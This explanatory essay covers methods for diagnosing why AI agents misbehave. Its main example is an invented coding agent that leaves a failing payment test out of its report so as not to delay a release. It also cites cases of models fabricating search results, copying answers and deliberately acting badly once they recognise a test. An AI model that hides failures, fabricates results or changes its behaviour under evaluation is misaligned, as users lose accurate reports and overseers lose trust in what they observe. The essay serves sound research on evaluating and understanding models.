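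Reading a model's activations without changing them seems to add little to reading the transcript alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with any of three tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents who saw only the transcript. The tools' output often mentioned both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never a causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for sophisticated ones. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that researchers often take readings after a model has acted, when a representation of having deceived someone could be mistaken for an intention to deceive.

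### A failing test missing from a report

In an invented example, a coding agent repairs a payment program, runs 40 tests and writes a report for the user. One test fails with the code E17, but in 60 of 100 runs the report doesn't mention the failure. The agent has been told in its instructions that its most important goal is to get the program released tonight and that any reported failure will delay the release, so it has a reason to leave the failure out.

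The investigators make one change at a time and run the agent another 100 times after each. They give a neutral reminder by having the software display the test results again, without comment, just before the report. They remove the reason by replacing the sentences about the release with equally long ones about the office calendar. They supply information by adding a line explaining that E17 means the program may charge customers twice. The table shows how many reports in 100 leave out the failure in each of four possible sets of results.

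| No change | Results shown again | Reason removed | E17 explained | What to suspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 58 | 6 | A lapse |
| 60 | 56 | 5 | 57 | Refraining |
| 60 | 57 | 61 | 5 | A representational gap |
| 60 | 59 | 62 | 58 | A fixed trained response, among other things |

If showing the results again cuts the omissions to 5, the agent had probably lost track of the failure. Explaining E17 would then help too, because the explanation also draws attention to the test. So an improvement after the explanation is evidence of a gap in the agent's understanding only if the reminder alone does little. In that case, the agent saw the code but didn't recognize it as a failure the user needed to know about.

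If the reminder changes little but removing the release goal cuts the omissions to 5, the agent was probably leaving out the failure to avoid delaying the release. This is good evidence of refraining, because the agent had a reason to omit the failure and still omitted it when reminded. The investigators could strengthen the case by finding a representation of the delayed release in the agent's activations and weakening that representation while the agent writes the report.

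Small differences in the table may be due to chance. If the true rate is 60%, two sets of 100 runs can easily differ by up to about 14 percentage points. With 30 runs per set, the number Karvonen and colleagues used, the margin would be about 25 points, enough to hide a real but moderate effect.

If nothing helps, training may have taught the agent to end reports on a positive note whatever the results. The investigators could ask for a table of test results instead of a written report. If the failure appeared in the table, the habit would seem to be tied to a style of writing. But the agent might also have a reason that nobody has thought of. The forum post describes a case where Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing fake damaging claims about Anthropic and made up other results in their place. The model seemed to be protecting the company. Anthropic investigated and found that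 the model had taken the claims for planted text meant to hijack it, which it had been trained to ignore. A test that removed its supposed loyalty to Anthropic wouldn't have revealed this reason.

### Where the checks mislead

A reminder can give a system a new reason to act. When the test results appear a second time, an agent that was hiding the failure might infer that someone is checking and decide that hiding it is too risky. The omissions would drop to 5, and the investigators would wrongly suspect a lapse. To test for this, they could run the agent another 100 times, telling it that a manager will read the report closely but not mentioning the tests. If this reduces omissions as much as the reminder did, forgetting probably didn't cause them. The self-check that stopped Kimi from copying answers has the same weakness, since asking about a practice after every turn implies that somebody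 objects to it.

Editing a scenario to remove one reason can also change other things. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues call this the main difficulty with their method in *Why Did My Model Do That?*: "how can you determine what your counterfactual actually changes?" They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors and gave it a legal file revealing that the company's main client used its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and removing several suspected reasons together reduced it to about 3%. Moving the story from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect on its own, but it did once other reasons were removed. An investigator who tests reasons only one at a time may therefore dismiss one that matters.

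Testing many factors together has the opposite problem. If an investigator removes enough from a situation, almost any behaviour will disappear, which is weak evidence of which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues also suggested that OpenAI's o3 misbehaved in another test because it was confused about what the user wanted. In a later discussion, *Why did my model do that*, one of them wrote that confusion was consistent with the evidence but "far from conclusive". *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper that includes the case of Kimi avoiding work, calls for agreement between independent experiments, which is a sensible standard when nobody knows the true cause.

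A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Kimi K2.5 sometimes remarked that the investor email looked like a simulation, but it disclosed the surveillance about equally often whether or not it said so. This comparison covers only the suspicions the model wrote down. Suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. The forum post reports that Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was looking for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose. An agent that thought the failing test was part of a game might leave it out for the same reason, and investigators would then learn little about how the agent behaves in real work.

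### What a rate says about one run

A system can leave the same thing undone for different reasons on different occasions, as a person may sometimes forget to call her mother and sometimes avoid it. Suppose the reminder cuts the omissions from 60 to 30, and removing the release goal also cuts them to 30. Half of the omissions might be lapses and half deliberate. Or 30 of them might each require both a lapse of attention and a reason not to look again, while the other 30 come from something else. Making both changes at once would help distinguish these possibilities, because it should leave almost no omissions in the first case and about 30 in the second.

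Even a clear result leaves some doubt about a particular report. If the reminder cuts omissions from 60 to 5 in a hundred runs, it would have prevented at least 55 of the 60, or about 92%, because at most five runs can go wrong both with and without it. A user whose report left out the failure can therefore be fairly confident that a reminder would have helped. But the report could be one of the few that a reminder wouldn't have changed, and in those the agent may have been hiding the failure. If lapses and deliberate omissions were equally common, a user relying on the rate alone would have only a 50% chance of judging a report correctly.

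The best way to narrow this down is to restore the original run to the moment before the agent began the report, with everything it had already written, and let it continue many times with and without each change. If the agent had already written "mentioning E17 would delay the release", it might leave out the failure in nearly every continuation, even with the results displayed again. That would be much stronger evidence about this report than a rate from 100 fresh starts, although a random choice between tokens may still have decided how the original run ended.
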